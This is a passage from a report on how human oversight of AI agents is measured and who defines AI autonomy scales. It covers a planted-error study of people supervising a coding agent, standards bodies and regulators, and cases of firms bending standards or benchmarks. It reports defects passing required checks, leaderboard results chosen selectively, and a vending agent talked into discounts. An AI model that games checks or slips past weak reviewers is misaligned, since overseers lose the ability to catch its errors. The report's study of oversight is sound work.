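Rejection rates are especially hard to interpret. Suppose the system gets one invoice in 1,000 wrong, and a clerk approves 300 in a day without rejecting any. If errors occur independently, there is a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) that the batch contained no errors, so a careful reviewer would probably have approved every invoice, as a careless one would.

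Planted errors help because the company knows the right answer. If it slips 20 false invoices into the queue and the clerk stops 8, the catch rate is 40%, but with so few invoices the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. If the clerk stops 80 of 200, the range narrows to about 33% to 47%. The company also needs a second check to prevent payment of any false invoices the clerk approves.

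### A test with planted errors

Dissanayake and colleagues used planted errors to test how well people oversee a coding agent. Each of 36 participants, most with intermediate Python skills, completed six short tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a visible failure and one with a silent defect. The programs with silent defects passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before submitting their work. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

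In one task, the agent's program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again might not expose the error, but a participant could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39%. Few of them had simply clicked through:

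| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages. In five tasks, participants had the evidence in front of them but didn't realise what it meant. If a log had recorded only whether someone ran a test, nearly all of these people would have counted as active supervisors.

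Asking the supervisors would not have helped much either. They had rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 missed defects with confidence ratings (79%), and they were about as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but mainly when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks.

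Time was a better sign, with participants spending an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the program after finding the defect, so a minimum reviewing time wouldn't necessarily improve detection by as much. Participants also went without typing for 62% of the time when they fixed the defect, compared with 42.5% when they didn't. Software that measures oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes could therefore penalise people for stopping to think.

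Programming skill also mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This is some evidence against assuming that Anthropic's experienced users have learned when to step in, although Dissanayake and colleagues tested far fewer people and only on short tasks.

The 39% figure can't be applied directly to office work. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average depends on which defects were included. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that serious work would get more checking. But four of the six programs contained a defect, far more than most workplaces would tolerate, and people who rarely see errors may be less alert to them.

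An approval step that stops four errors in ten is more than a formality, but its reviewer is not a reliable safeguard. The autonomy scales have no level for this, so an assessor could report the catch rate next to the level and say what kinds of error the test included.

The test can also change the behaviour it measures. After seeing how their first three programs had done, participants fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. A visible failure may briefly have a similar effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between, although the latter group included just six people. If the pattern holds, a company that plants many errors in one week and tells its clerks the results will probably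 measure a higher catch rate than they achieve the rest of the year.

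## Who writes the scales and by what procedure

Five kinds of author define levels of AI autonomy. They differ in who has a say in the definitions and in what obliges anyone to use them.

| Author | Who may take part | Who decides | Who pays | What makes the scale binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International body (ISO/IEC) | Experts sent by national standards bodies | National bodies, by vote | Members' dues, sales of standards, the experts' employers | A law or contract that refers to it |
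| Professional or trade association (SAE, the AMA, TM Forum) | Volunteers, appointed panellists or staff of member firms | A committee or panel | Dues, sales, licences, the participants' employers | A regulator, insurer or customer that adopts it |
| Public regulator (the EU's aviation agency) | Agency staff; anyone may comment | The agency, and the European Commission for regulations | Public money and fees from the industry | Law, once the rules are final |
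| Research consortium (MLCommons) | Members and invited researchers | The people drafting it, so far | Mainly members | A bank or supervisor that chooses to use it |
| Single firm, consultancy or laboratory | Its own staff | Its managers | The organisation itself | Internal rules, or contracts with customers |

A single firm has the simplest procedure. At ExxonMobil, Zheng and colleagues chose five levels of permitted autonomy because they thought five would separate real differences in behaviour and still be practical for reviewers. No outsider had a vote, which is reasonable for a scale that governs only the company's own projects. The lack of an outside vote becomes a problem if a seller writes a scale this way and then uses it to compare its product with competitors'.

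Writing a new scale also takes little effort. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States has its own five levels for dividing a task between people and machines, from "machine-assisted" to "machine only". It cites both SAE's driving scale and the international standard on AI terms, but uses neither unchanged.

### The international scale

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI. Its vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), is better known by its number, 22989. It includes a scale of automation for any kind of AI system:

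| Step | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No automation | The operator fully controls the system |
| Assistance | The system assists an operator |
| Partial automation | Some functions run automatically, but an outside agent stays in control |
| Conditional automation | The system keeps doing a specific job, and an outside agent is ready to take over |
| High automation | The system does parts of its mission without outside intervention |
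| Full automation | The system does its whole mission without outside intervention |
| Autonomy | The system can change its own goals or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight |

The top step of this standard, autonomy, is unusual, and hardly any product sold as autonomous would reach it. A car that could drive anywhere without help would be fully automated, but it would be autonomous only if it could also decide to do something other than drive people where they asked to go.

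The "outside agent", like the user in Feng and colleagues' levels, doesn't have to be a person. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) uses these steps to describe the supervision of general-purpose AI and notes that the supervisor can be a simple rule-based program.

People take part through their country's standards body, and each body has one vote. A country with hundreds of AI companies therefore has no more votes than a country with none, although it can send more experts to write the drafts. Once the committee agrees on a text, it circulates a draft, which needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, according to ISO (2026). The final draft must meet the same threshold.

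The standard is voluntary for firms, but it places some obligations on national standards bodies. Europe's standards organisation, CEN, approved it without changes in June 2023, and the national bodies of 34 countries then had until the end of that year to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. A French software company may still describe its product with any levels it likes, and the product cannot fail the standard, because the document only defines terms and sets no requirements.

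The vocabulary came out in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT. National bodies voted on an addition about generative AI between August and November 2025, as recorded in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* (2025). Most of the AI agents that companies now want to grade appeared in between, though three years is not slow for an international standard.

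### The aviation levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation safety rules. Unlike SAE or ISO, it can refuse to approve a product. Its concept paper of March 2024 sets out three levels of AI, each divided into two parts. EASA (2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, also describes a Level 0.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
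|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Has no direct contact with the system |
| 1A | Augments the person's abilities | Makes every decision and carries out every action |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Makes every decision and carries out every action |
| 2A | Does its tasks under a set division of labour | Oversees everything and can override it at any time |
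| 2B | Shares a goal with the person and adjusts the division of labour as they go | Oversees everything and can override it at any time |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Monitors remotely |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Is not involved |

A Level 1 system never carries out an action itself, so a system that acts only after the pilot approves is already at Level 2. In EASA's example of Level 2B, the pilot and the AI bring an aircraft down together. The AI controls the speed, using the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude.

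EASA's scale mostly grades systems by how much authority the AI has, but the step from 2A to 2B is based on teamwork. Although the AI gains no authority, because the person can override it at both levels, a 2B system must communicate well enough to renegotiate who does what during the flight.

At Levels 1 and 2, the person remains accountable for the operation, and EASA sees no need to change current practice. It expects Level 3 to require new thinking about who is accountable, because the system then has full authority to make and carry out decisions.

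EASA decides which products it will consider based on both their level and how much damage a failure could do, so a harmless system and a dangerous one at the same level face different checks. For now, it excludes AI trained on labelled examples from components in the most critical categories, and it accepts AI that learns from unlabelled data only where a failure would do little damage.

EASA states that it based the levels on industry's forecasts of how companies would introduce AI, starting with assistance and moving towards more autonomy. Regulators need to learn about future products, and the firms developing those products know the most about them. But a scale based on the firms' plans implies that the highest level is the natural end point.

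Pilots have objected to this. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association argues that people must remain the only decision-makers, and warns against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority. The objection applies to Level 2 as well as Level 3. Defining a level does not approve any product at that level, and EASA can reasonably reply that it needs the category to set conditions. But the pilots have a point, because a manufacturer can plan and argue for a Level 2 system much more easily once the regulator has published guidance for one.

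The same article shows how a definition can shift when people repeat it. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a flight school, describes Level 3B as AI whose decisions people cannot override. EASA's text calls those decisions unsupervised, but an unsupervised system could still have an off switch.

EASA is writing the levels into law. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, its plan for the new rules, calls for the agency to draft them with outside support, followed by a "light" impact assessment and a public consultation. The plan lists 17 sets of rules to amend, including those on airworthiness, drones and ground handling. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A second will connect the general rules to those for each part of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a new version of the concept paper for ten weeks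 of comments, adding guidance for Level 3.

For now the concept paper isn't binding, and EASA says it is not yet definitive guidance. But the agency can already refer to it when certifying a particular product, so a manufacturer that ignores it would be taking a considerable risk.

### From proposal to publication under ANSI's rules

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private non-profit that accredits the organisations that write American standards. An accredited organisation can submit a document for approval as an American National Standard if it has followed the procedure in ANSI (2025). To illustrate that procedure with an invented standard, suppose an accredited association of accounting-software companies wants to define autonomy levels for systems that pay invoices.

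**Notice.** The association announces the project in ANSI's weekly bulletin, explaining why the standard is needed and whom it affects. One notice in ANSI's *Standards Action* (2026), for a standard on forensic anthropology records, lists six interest categories, including academics, producers, and government and non-government users. Anyone with a direct interest then has 30 days to respond. If someone objects in writing that the project duplicates or conflicts with another American National Standard, the association must discuss the objection with the affected groups before continuing, but the outcome of that discussion isn't binding. This check covers only existing and proposed American National Standards. The MLCommons draft is neither, so the check wouldn't catch a scale that duplicated it.

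**Openness.** Anyone with a direct and material interest may take part in the committee that votes on the standard. The association can't require voters to join it, impose undue financial barriers or set unreasonable technical qualifications. A supplier worried about late payments could ask for a seat, and so could a clerks' union.

**Balance.** The committee sorts its members into interest categories and has to consider at least three: producers, users and "general interest". ANSI's rules state that no category, organisation or individual *shall* dominate, and that the process *should* have a balance of interests. The customary test of balance depends on the subject:

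- For a safety standard, no category has more than one-third of the members.
- For any other standard, no category has a majority.

On a committee of 21, software companies could have up to seven seats if the standard counted as a safety standard and up to ten if it didn't. A standard for paying invoices probably wouldn't count as a safety standard, although its wording could determine how easily a thief gets paid.

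**Public comment.** The association publishes the draft for comment through ANSI. Woodshop News' *Public Comment Period Open for Industry Safety Standards* (2026) reports that two woodworking machinery standards were open for 45 days that summer. The comment period may overlap with the committee's final vote. If the association then changes the substance of the draft, it must open the change to comment too.

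Consensus doesn't require everyone to agree. In ANSI's example of an acceptable rule, a majority of the committee must cast a vote, counting abstentions, and at least two-thirds of the votes other than abstentions must be in favour. Every member must have the chance to vote but doesn't have to take it. If eleven members of the committee of 21 returned a ballot and three of them abstained, six of the remaining eight votes would be enough, so fewer than a third of the members could approve the standard.

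**Objections.** Suppose a bank objects that the draft counts one click on a batch of 500 payments as human approval. The association doesn't have to accept the argument, but it must try to resolve the objection and tell the bank in writing what it decided and why. If the bank isn't satisfied, the association must tell it about the right to appeal and pass the objection to the whole committee, whose members can then change their votes.

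The bank appeals first to the association and then to ANSI. It has to prove that a procedural failure harmed it, and it may have to pay a fee, though it can ask for a reduction. An appeal can succeed if the committee never properly considered the batch-approval problem, but it will probably fail if the committee did consider it and reached a bad answer.

**Approval.** An ANSI board reviews the evidence that the association followed the procedure, including any unresolved objections. The board must also reject a standard that is against the public interest or contains unfair provisions, so the bank can also object to the content on those grounds. Some developers can approve their own standards without this board, subject to regular audits.

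**Revision.** The association must revise the standard or reaffirm it unchanged within five years. Otherwise, ANSI withdraws the standard unless ANSI has granted an extension. After ten years without revision or reaffirmation, withdrawal is automatic. The standard can last much longer than a bank's profile under the MLCommons draft, which lasts a month, because a definition of "approval" doesn't go out of date with each software update.

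Under ANSI's rules, the standard also can't require a particular company's product or a named testing body. It may require independent testing for health, safety or environmental reasons, but the buyer or seller must be free to choose the tester. The association therefore couldn't use the standard to make its own paid checking service the only way to obtain a level.

After publication, only the association can issue an official interpretation of the standard. If a customer asks whether a batch click counts as approval, the same organisation that wrote the ambiguous sentence answers the question. The association can also withdraw the standard without asking the committee to vote.

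### What the balance rule leaves out

A balance rule limits who holds the seats, but it can't give members equal influence. A large software company can pay an engineer to read every draft and attend every meeting. A small firm that uses the software may have nobody to spare, and the clerk whose job is changing would have to take part unpaid. The rule against undue financial barriers limits only the fees the association charges, so it doesn't compensate anyone for the time that participation takes.

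In an overview of its requirements, ANSI (2025) explains that consumers can show how people really use and misuse a product, and suggests that standards developers point them to the sections they would care about. ANSI doesn't require developers to pay consumers' costs, but some do, and ANSI has a fund to help.

Even the one-third limit is flexible. ANSI calls it a historical criterion and allows developers to get a different formula approved. A committee that misses the target must try to recruit the missing groups, but ANSI does not say it must stop work until they join. No one has to test whether one interest dominated unless somebody complains in writing that it did. AARST (2026), an association of radon specialists, applies the one-third limit to all its standards committees, but it also uses the word "should".

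The categories are a matter of judgement too. The association could put sellers of invoice software in one category and the consultants who install it in another, and the two could then hold most of the seats. ANSI forbids developers to invent categories to avoid the balance rule, but consultants have some interests of their own, so that purpose would be hard to prove. It helps that ANSI classifies consultants by their employers or sponsors, and that interested parties can request each member's affiliation and category, if they know to ask.

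### The World Trade Organization's principles

In 2000 a committee of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed on six principles for writing international standards: transparency; openness; impartiality and consensus; effectiveness and relevance; coherence; and attention to the needs of developing countries. WTO members have agreed to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where suitable ones exist, and a standard that meets the principles has a stronger claim to be used this way.

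Much of this overlaps with ANSI's rules. Both call for notice, open participation, consideration of everyone's views and an effort to avoid conflicting standards. ANSI has also adopted the WTO requirement that the comment period total at least 60 days if an interested party in a member country asks, with exceptions for urgent matters such as safety.

The rules differ because they address different problems. The WTO is mainly concerned that rich countries will write standards that shut out other countries' products, so it asks standards bodies to help developing countries take part. ANSI is more concerned about one industry or company controlling a committee, so it divides members by economic interest and provides an appeals process. The WTO principles don't limit any group's share of the seats, so an international committee could have experts from 40 countries and still consist mostly of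 people who work for software companies.

### How a voluntary scale becomes binding

Standards bodies rarely have the power to make anyone use a scale. Other people give it force by referring to it.

A legislature or regulator can write the scale into law, as California did when it tied its permits to SAE's levels. The rule can name a fixed edition, which keeps the law stable but lets it go out of date, as California's had by the time of the dispute over Tesla. Or the law can follow each new edition, as it does with the AMA's billing codes. The AMA's panel can then vote to change what American doctors write on a claim, without new legislation. That keeps the codes current, but it gives a private panel a power that people usually expect a public body to have.

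Buyers can do something similar without a law. A city that wants software to pay its bills could state in its tender that the system must not exceed a certain level on a particular scale, and sellers would have to use that scale or lose the contract. If several large buyers chose the same scale, it would be compulsory in practice for anyone selling to them.

An insurer might ask for an invoice system's autonomy level before covering fraud losses, and charge less if a clerk approves each payment. The insured company would then have to keep the approval step or risk a dispute over its next claim. Unlike most readers of a brochure, the insurer could lose money if the stated level is false, so it has a reason to check.

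A seller could promise in a private contract that the system will stay at "Level 4", but the promise would mean little unless the contract named the scale and edition. A plain rule such as "no payment leaves without a clerk's approval" is safer, because a court could enforce it even if the scale's author later redefined the level.

### The EU: autonomy in the definition, standards for the details

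The EU's AI Act applies to systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy", but it doesn't grade those levels. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that most AI agents meet the Act's definition of an AI system. But the Act's main duties apply only to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its use. The high-risk category covers safety components of certain regulated products and eight areas of use, including education and the administration of justice. An agent that pays suppliers without supervision is probably not high-risk, because paying suppliers isn't one of those areas.

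The Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as effective human oversight, and leaves the technical detail to European standards. A firm that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. A firm may use another method, but it then has to show that the method is good enough, so the standards are hard to avoid in practice even though they are legally voluntary.

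The European Commission asked CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC for these standards in 2023. The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. The list does not include AI agents or levels of autonomy. The work was due in April 2025, but the first of the drafts, on quality management, reached public enquiry only that October.

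The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties themselves. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The delay gives the committees time to deal with agents, but nothing obliges them to produce an autonomy scale.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act's approach suits agents at all, because it assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on the market and that its risks then stay fairly stable. They illustrate the problem with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money, partly because staff talked the agent into discounts. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. An assessor who had tested it only at Anthropic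 would have been too optimistic about how it would perform at the newspaper.

They also find the Act's measures of performance (accuracy, consistency and robustness) a poor fit for a system that carries out long tasks by itself. Robustness comes closest to fitting. A standard for agents would probably need stated limits like those in the MLCommons draft. A level alone wouldn't supply those limits, so the EU programme's lack of a scale is less serious than its lack of any standard specifically about agents.

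Aviation is the exception. EASA's proposed rules, which are meant to carry the AI Act's high-risk requirements into aviation law, classify systems by how much authority the AI has. The EU may therefore end up with a legally significant scale of AI autonomy for cockpits and control towers but not for office work.

### The US: an initiative without levels

The United States has left most of this work to industry. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, launched a programme for AI agents on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three areas of work:

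- helping industry develop standards for agents, and supporting American leadership in international standards bodies
- encouraging open-source protocols, the shared technical rules that let agents and other software work together
- funding and conducting research on the security and identity of agents

NIST brings people together and does research, while companies and open-source developers write most of the standards. NIST argues that without common standards, agents from different firms won't work together and customers won't trust them. The announcement also lists American dominance in AI as a goal, which is different from protecting the people an agent affects.

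The initiative began with NIST asking for information on agent security by 9 March and for comments on a paper about agents' identity and authorisation by 2 April. It also planned to hold listening sessions, starting in April, about what was stopping particular industries from adopting AI. Anyone could respond to the written requests, but open requests don't require a balance of interests among respondents. A trade association with a policy department is much more likely to respond than a clerk who approves invoices.

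The launch document sets no levels of autonomy and doesn't promise any. The work it describes on identity and authorisation could still help people enforce a level. If an agent has a verifiable identity and a record of its permissions, a bank can check which agent sent a payment and whether it was allowed to. Without these, a seller may describe an approval step that doesn't exist in practice.

If NIST or an industry committee decided to write levels for agents, it could start from ALFUS, NIST's 2005 framework for unmanned systems.

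## How a scale comes to serve the people who wrote it

Balance rules and appeals make it harder for one firm to control a standards committee, but firms have other ways to bend a scale. They can influence how the committee interprets its text, where it draws the line between two levels, who does the checking, and which results the public sees. Most documented cases come from fields other than AI autonomy. Scales of AI autonomy are new, and few authors publish their deliberations.

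### Packing or misusing a committee

In 1971 Hydrolevel, a small American company, won a major customer from McDonnell & Miller, the leading maker of a safety device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. Hydrolevel's version had a short time delay so bubbles and surges in the water would not shut the boiler down.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote the boiler code, and a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part. Hoke (2011) recounts in *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* that the vice-president met the subcommittee's chairman, and the two helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it. ASME didn't know who had drafted the letter and passed it to the chairman to answer. Its procedure let him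 reply without consulting the subcommittee, as long as he called the reply unofficial.

His answer went out on ASME's letterhead. It said that a time delay gave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay at a safe level, and McDonnell & Miller began showing the letter to potential customers. ASME later issued a correction saying that a delay was acceptable if the fuel still stopped in time. By then many customers believed that Hydrolevel's device broke the code. Hydrolevel sued, but went bankrupt before the trial.

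McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and the chairman's employer for $75,000. ASME refused to settle, because it did not think it should answer for what volunteers had done without its permission, and it lost. The US Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) held that a standards body is liable when its volunteers misuse authority that it appears to have given them, even if they act only for their employers. The court reasoned that a narrower rule would encourage ASME to supervise its volunteers as little as possible. Hoke puts the judgment against ASME at $4.5 million.

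Nobody in this case changed a word of the code. An autonomy scale is probably easier to misuse in this way, because a word like "approval" is more open to interpretation than the water level in a boiler.

The second case involved a vote on an electrical code that the National Fire Protection Association publishes and many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 a maker of plastic tubing for electrical wires asked the association to add its product to the code, which already allowed steel tubing. An expert panel agreed, and the proposal then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting. According to the US Supreme Court's decision in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), Allied, the country's largest producer of steel tubing, and others in the steel industry packed the meeting with new members whose only job was to vote no.

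Allied's own lawyer gave the numbers at oral argument, as recorded in the transcript, *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation vs. Indian Head, Inc* (1988). Allied had signed up 155 people, including employees, sales agents and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies together had 230 votes, and the proposal failed by 394 to 390. Without those 230 votes, it would have passed by 390 to 164.

Allied had followed the association's rules, which let anyone vote after 30 days of membership, but the court decided that following them was no defence. It reasoned that private standards can help competition only if safeguards stop members with a financial interest from biasing the process, and that an association can't excuse its members' conduct by having rules that lack such safeguards. The jury had set damages at $3.8 million, which the law tripled.

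Allied corrupted the procedure, but it may have been partly right that the plastic tubing was dangerous. Its lawyer pointed to scientific evidence that the tubing was hazardous in a fire, and the association's directors gave unresolved safety doubts as one reason for a later refusal. When the association admitted the tubing in 1984, it did so only for buildings of up to three storeys. The jury also found that the tubing's maker had received a full appeal after the vote.

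### Placing a threshold where one's own product passes

Suppose three companies sell invoice systems, which process 92%, 88% and 85% of invoices without a person. The first company proposes that "Level 4" should start at 90%, and the third proposes 85%. Both can give respectable reasons, and no figure is obviously correct, so it is hard to prove that either company chose its threshold to suit its own product. No clear case of this has come to light in an AI autonomy scale. Huawei's large part in the telecom questionnaire raises that suspicion but doesn't prove it.

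The nearest documented case concerns a whole standard rather than a number. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, describes how CEN and CENELEC's joint AI committee, JTC 21, began work on a quality management standard for the EU's AI Act. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who long took part in standard-setting, told the group that when a committee starts without a draft, firms send in their own policies because complying costs them less if the standard is close to what they already do.

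An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed. The Microsoft employee who had edited it was also the editor for the European work. According to an unnamed member of both committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt the international text.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation runs itself, while the AI Act covers products. The standard also treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act treats it as risk to people's health, safety and rights. Under the standard's definition, a firm could have weighed harm to the public against its own opportunities and profit. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) confirmed the mismatch, and the Commission later ruled the standard unsuitable for this purpose.

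The committee instead went through the international text line by line and wrote a different one. The dispute had delayed the start of this work by more than a year. The law firm bulletin *Horizon Scanner* (Arthur Cox, 2026) reports that the Commission has now published the reference to the resulting standard, EN 18286:2026, a step that gives the standard legal effect.

The push therefore failed, and it may not have been an attempt at capture, since firms that already used ISO/IEC 42001 in other countries had an honest reason to want one standard instead of two. The Commission could reject the standard because it could compare it with the Act. Most autonomy scales have no such law to be compared with, so nobody can show that a threshold departs from what legislators intended.

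### Shopping for the easiest certifier

A firm that can't influence one assessor may be able to choose another. The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole analysed this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006). In their model, the owner of a technology wants users to adopt it, but the users don't know how good it is. The owner can ask a certifier, such as a standards body, to examine it. Certifiers differ in how much they care about the owner's profit compared with the users' benefit. One that cares more about the owner will endorse weaker technologies, so users learn less from its endorsement.

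The owner therefore doesn't simply choose the most lenient certifier. It chooses the most lenient one whose endorsement will still persuade users. To see why, suppose that a product's quality could be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and that buyers want an expected quality of at least 60. These numbers are invented:

| Certifier's pass mark | Average quality of products that pass | Do buyers accept it? | Chance of passing |
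|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | No | 90% |
| 20 | 60 | Yes | 80% |
| 50 | 75 | Yes | 50% |

The seller picks the certifier with a pass mark of 20. Now suppose a less promising product's quality could be anything from 0 to 80. A pass mark of 20 implies an average quality of only 50, so this seller needs a certifier with a pass mark of 40. It could also make a concession to users, such as a lower price. The model makes the surprising prediction that sellers of weak products need stricter certifiers than sellers of strong ones, and have to offer users more.

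Lerner and Tirole tested the idea with Benjamin Chiao in *The Rules of Standard-Setting Organizations* (2007). They found that organisations friendlier to technology owners asked for fewer concessions, and that better standards tended to go to friendlier organisations. These findings are correlations, and none of the standards bodies studied graded AI agents.

The model is fairly reassuring, but only because its users know how lenient each certifier is. A buyer who reads "Level 4" on a brochure often doesn't know which scale the seller used, let alone who checked the claim. The choice of scale alone can matter a lot, since the robotic laboratory A-Lab fits Level 3 on one scale and counts as Level 5 on another. If buyers also treat all certificates as equal, the seller has no reason to pay for a stricter certificate than the most lenient one available.

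### Choosing which results to publish

Even a fair test misleads if a firm can take it many times and publish only its best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh and colleagues, 2025) documents this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks the models by these votes. The ranking measures what people like, not autonomy, but AI companies advertise their positions on it.

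The researchers examined about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. A few companies could test unreleased versions privately and then choose which to make public. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models.

Luck alone can make this worthwhile. If chance typically moves a score by 10 points in either direction, the best of 27 identical models will score about 20 points too high on average. The researchers measured the effect of chance by entering one model twice under different names, and the two copies scored 17 points apart.

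They also found that the site's data was unevenly distributed. OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of it and Google's 19.2%, while 83 models with openly available weights together received 29.7%. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related automatic test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model might gain less on the live Arena site.

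LMArena, which runs the site, replied that the study contained factual errors and that its simulation of private testing was flawed. It said that any provider could submit models for testing, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that it published scores only for models that providers released. It saw nothing wrong with helping a company find out which version people prefer.

The last point is reasonable if the company then releases that version. New votes after the release will also remove most of the luck from its score. But in April 2025 Meta reached second place with an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, not the version it released to the public. The public version later entered the ranking in 32nd place. LMArena changed its policy and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

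Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised and had also tested models in private. That is a reason to check their estimates, but it doesn't account for the 27 versions or the gap between the two Llama models. A telecom operator can be selective in the same way about its autonomy scores when it decides which scenarios to submit or which faults to use as evidence.

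### Paying for the test

Tests cost money, and the companies that want them are often those whose models will be tested. Epoch AI, the research group whose test of real office work appeared earlier, also runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that it announced in November 2024. In December, OpenAI reported that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed only around that time that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

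In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch AI complained online that mathematicians who wrote the problems had not been told of OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, admitted that Epoch AI had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder, since its contract had prevented disclosure until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, with only a verbal agreement not to train its models on them.

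Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 in any way. He said it downloaded the problems long after fixing the training data, and looked at the results only after choosing the version to announce.

When OpenAI announced its result for o3, the public had to take the word of a company reporting its own score on a test it had paid for. Epoch AI ran the released version of o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10%. Epoch AI gave several innocent explanations for the difference from OpenAI's result: OpenAI may have let the model compute for longer, the two tests used different sets of problems, and the released model was not the one from December. The two companies' accounts are compatible, and no evidence has emerged that OpenAI cheated.

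Epoch AI has since disclosed OpenAI's funding and access, and it keeps some solutions from OpenAI so that it can compare results on problems whose solutions OpenAI does and doesn't have. In 2026 it added a collection of unsolved problems, so no company could have been given the answers. The funding doesn't seem to have given OpenAI a lasting advantage, since its model came well behind Anthropic's in Epoch AI's November test of real work.

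### Requirements that small rivals can't afford

A requirement can favour large firms even if it applies equally to everyone. If a certificate costs €200,000, that is 0.02% of revenue for a seller with €1 billion in revenue and 10% for one with €2 million. The firm that wrote the requirement may pay even less, because it probably already keeps the necessary records.

American toy safety law is a real example of rules that burdened small firms more than large ones. After a series of recalls in 2007, including recalls of Mattel toys with lead paint, Congress required independent testing of children's products. The law let large companies use their own laboratories if these met conditions on independence, and regulators approved Mattel's in 2009. Workshops that made a few hundred wooden toys had to pay outside laboratories until Congress eased the rules for small producers in 2011. Congress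 wrote the law, not Mattel, so this is not an example of a firm controlling a standard.

Even reading the standards costs money. NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024), from a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, found that it would cost more than $1,700 to buy the standards people had cited in the agency's consultation on AI. Microsoft can easily afford that, but the price may put off a two-person company or a charity that only wants to know whether the standards concern it.

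An unknown seller may need a strict certificate more than a famous one does, because buyers have no other reason to trust it, so an expensive test isn't necessarily a sign of capture. A requirement is more suspicious when it adds a lot of cost but gives buyers little information about how the system works.

### Why the bias has no fixed direction

Firms overstate a level when a high level sells and understate it when a high level brings duties. In the simplest calculation, a false claim pays if

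gain > chance of detection × penalty

In this invented example, two firms each have a system that really operates at Level 3. They keep the gain even if someone catches them.

| | High level attracts customers | High level brings duties |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | Level 4 | Level 2 |
| Gain | €2 million in extra profit | €3 million saved on tests, insurance and liability |
| Penalty if caught | €5 million | €20 million |
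| Chance of detection | 10% | 5% |
| Expected penalty | €0.5 million | €1 million |
| Expected net gain | €1.5 million | €2 million |
| Chance of detection at which the claim stops paying | 40% | 15% |

The firm seeking customers would lose some by claiming Level 2, and the firm seeking fewer duties would take on more by claiming Level 4. Telecom operators are mostly in the first firm's position. Tesla was in both, since it told California's regulator that its system was Level 2 but sold it as "Full Self-Driving".

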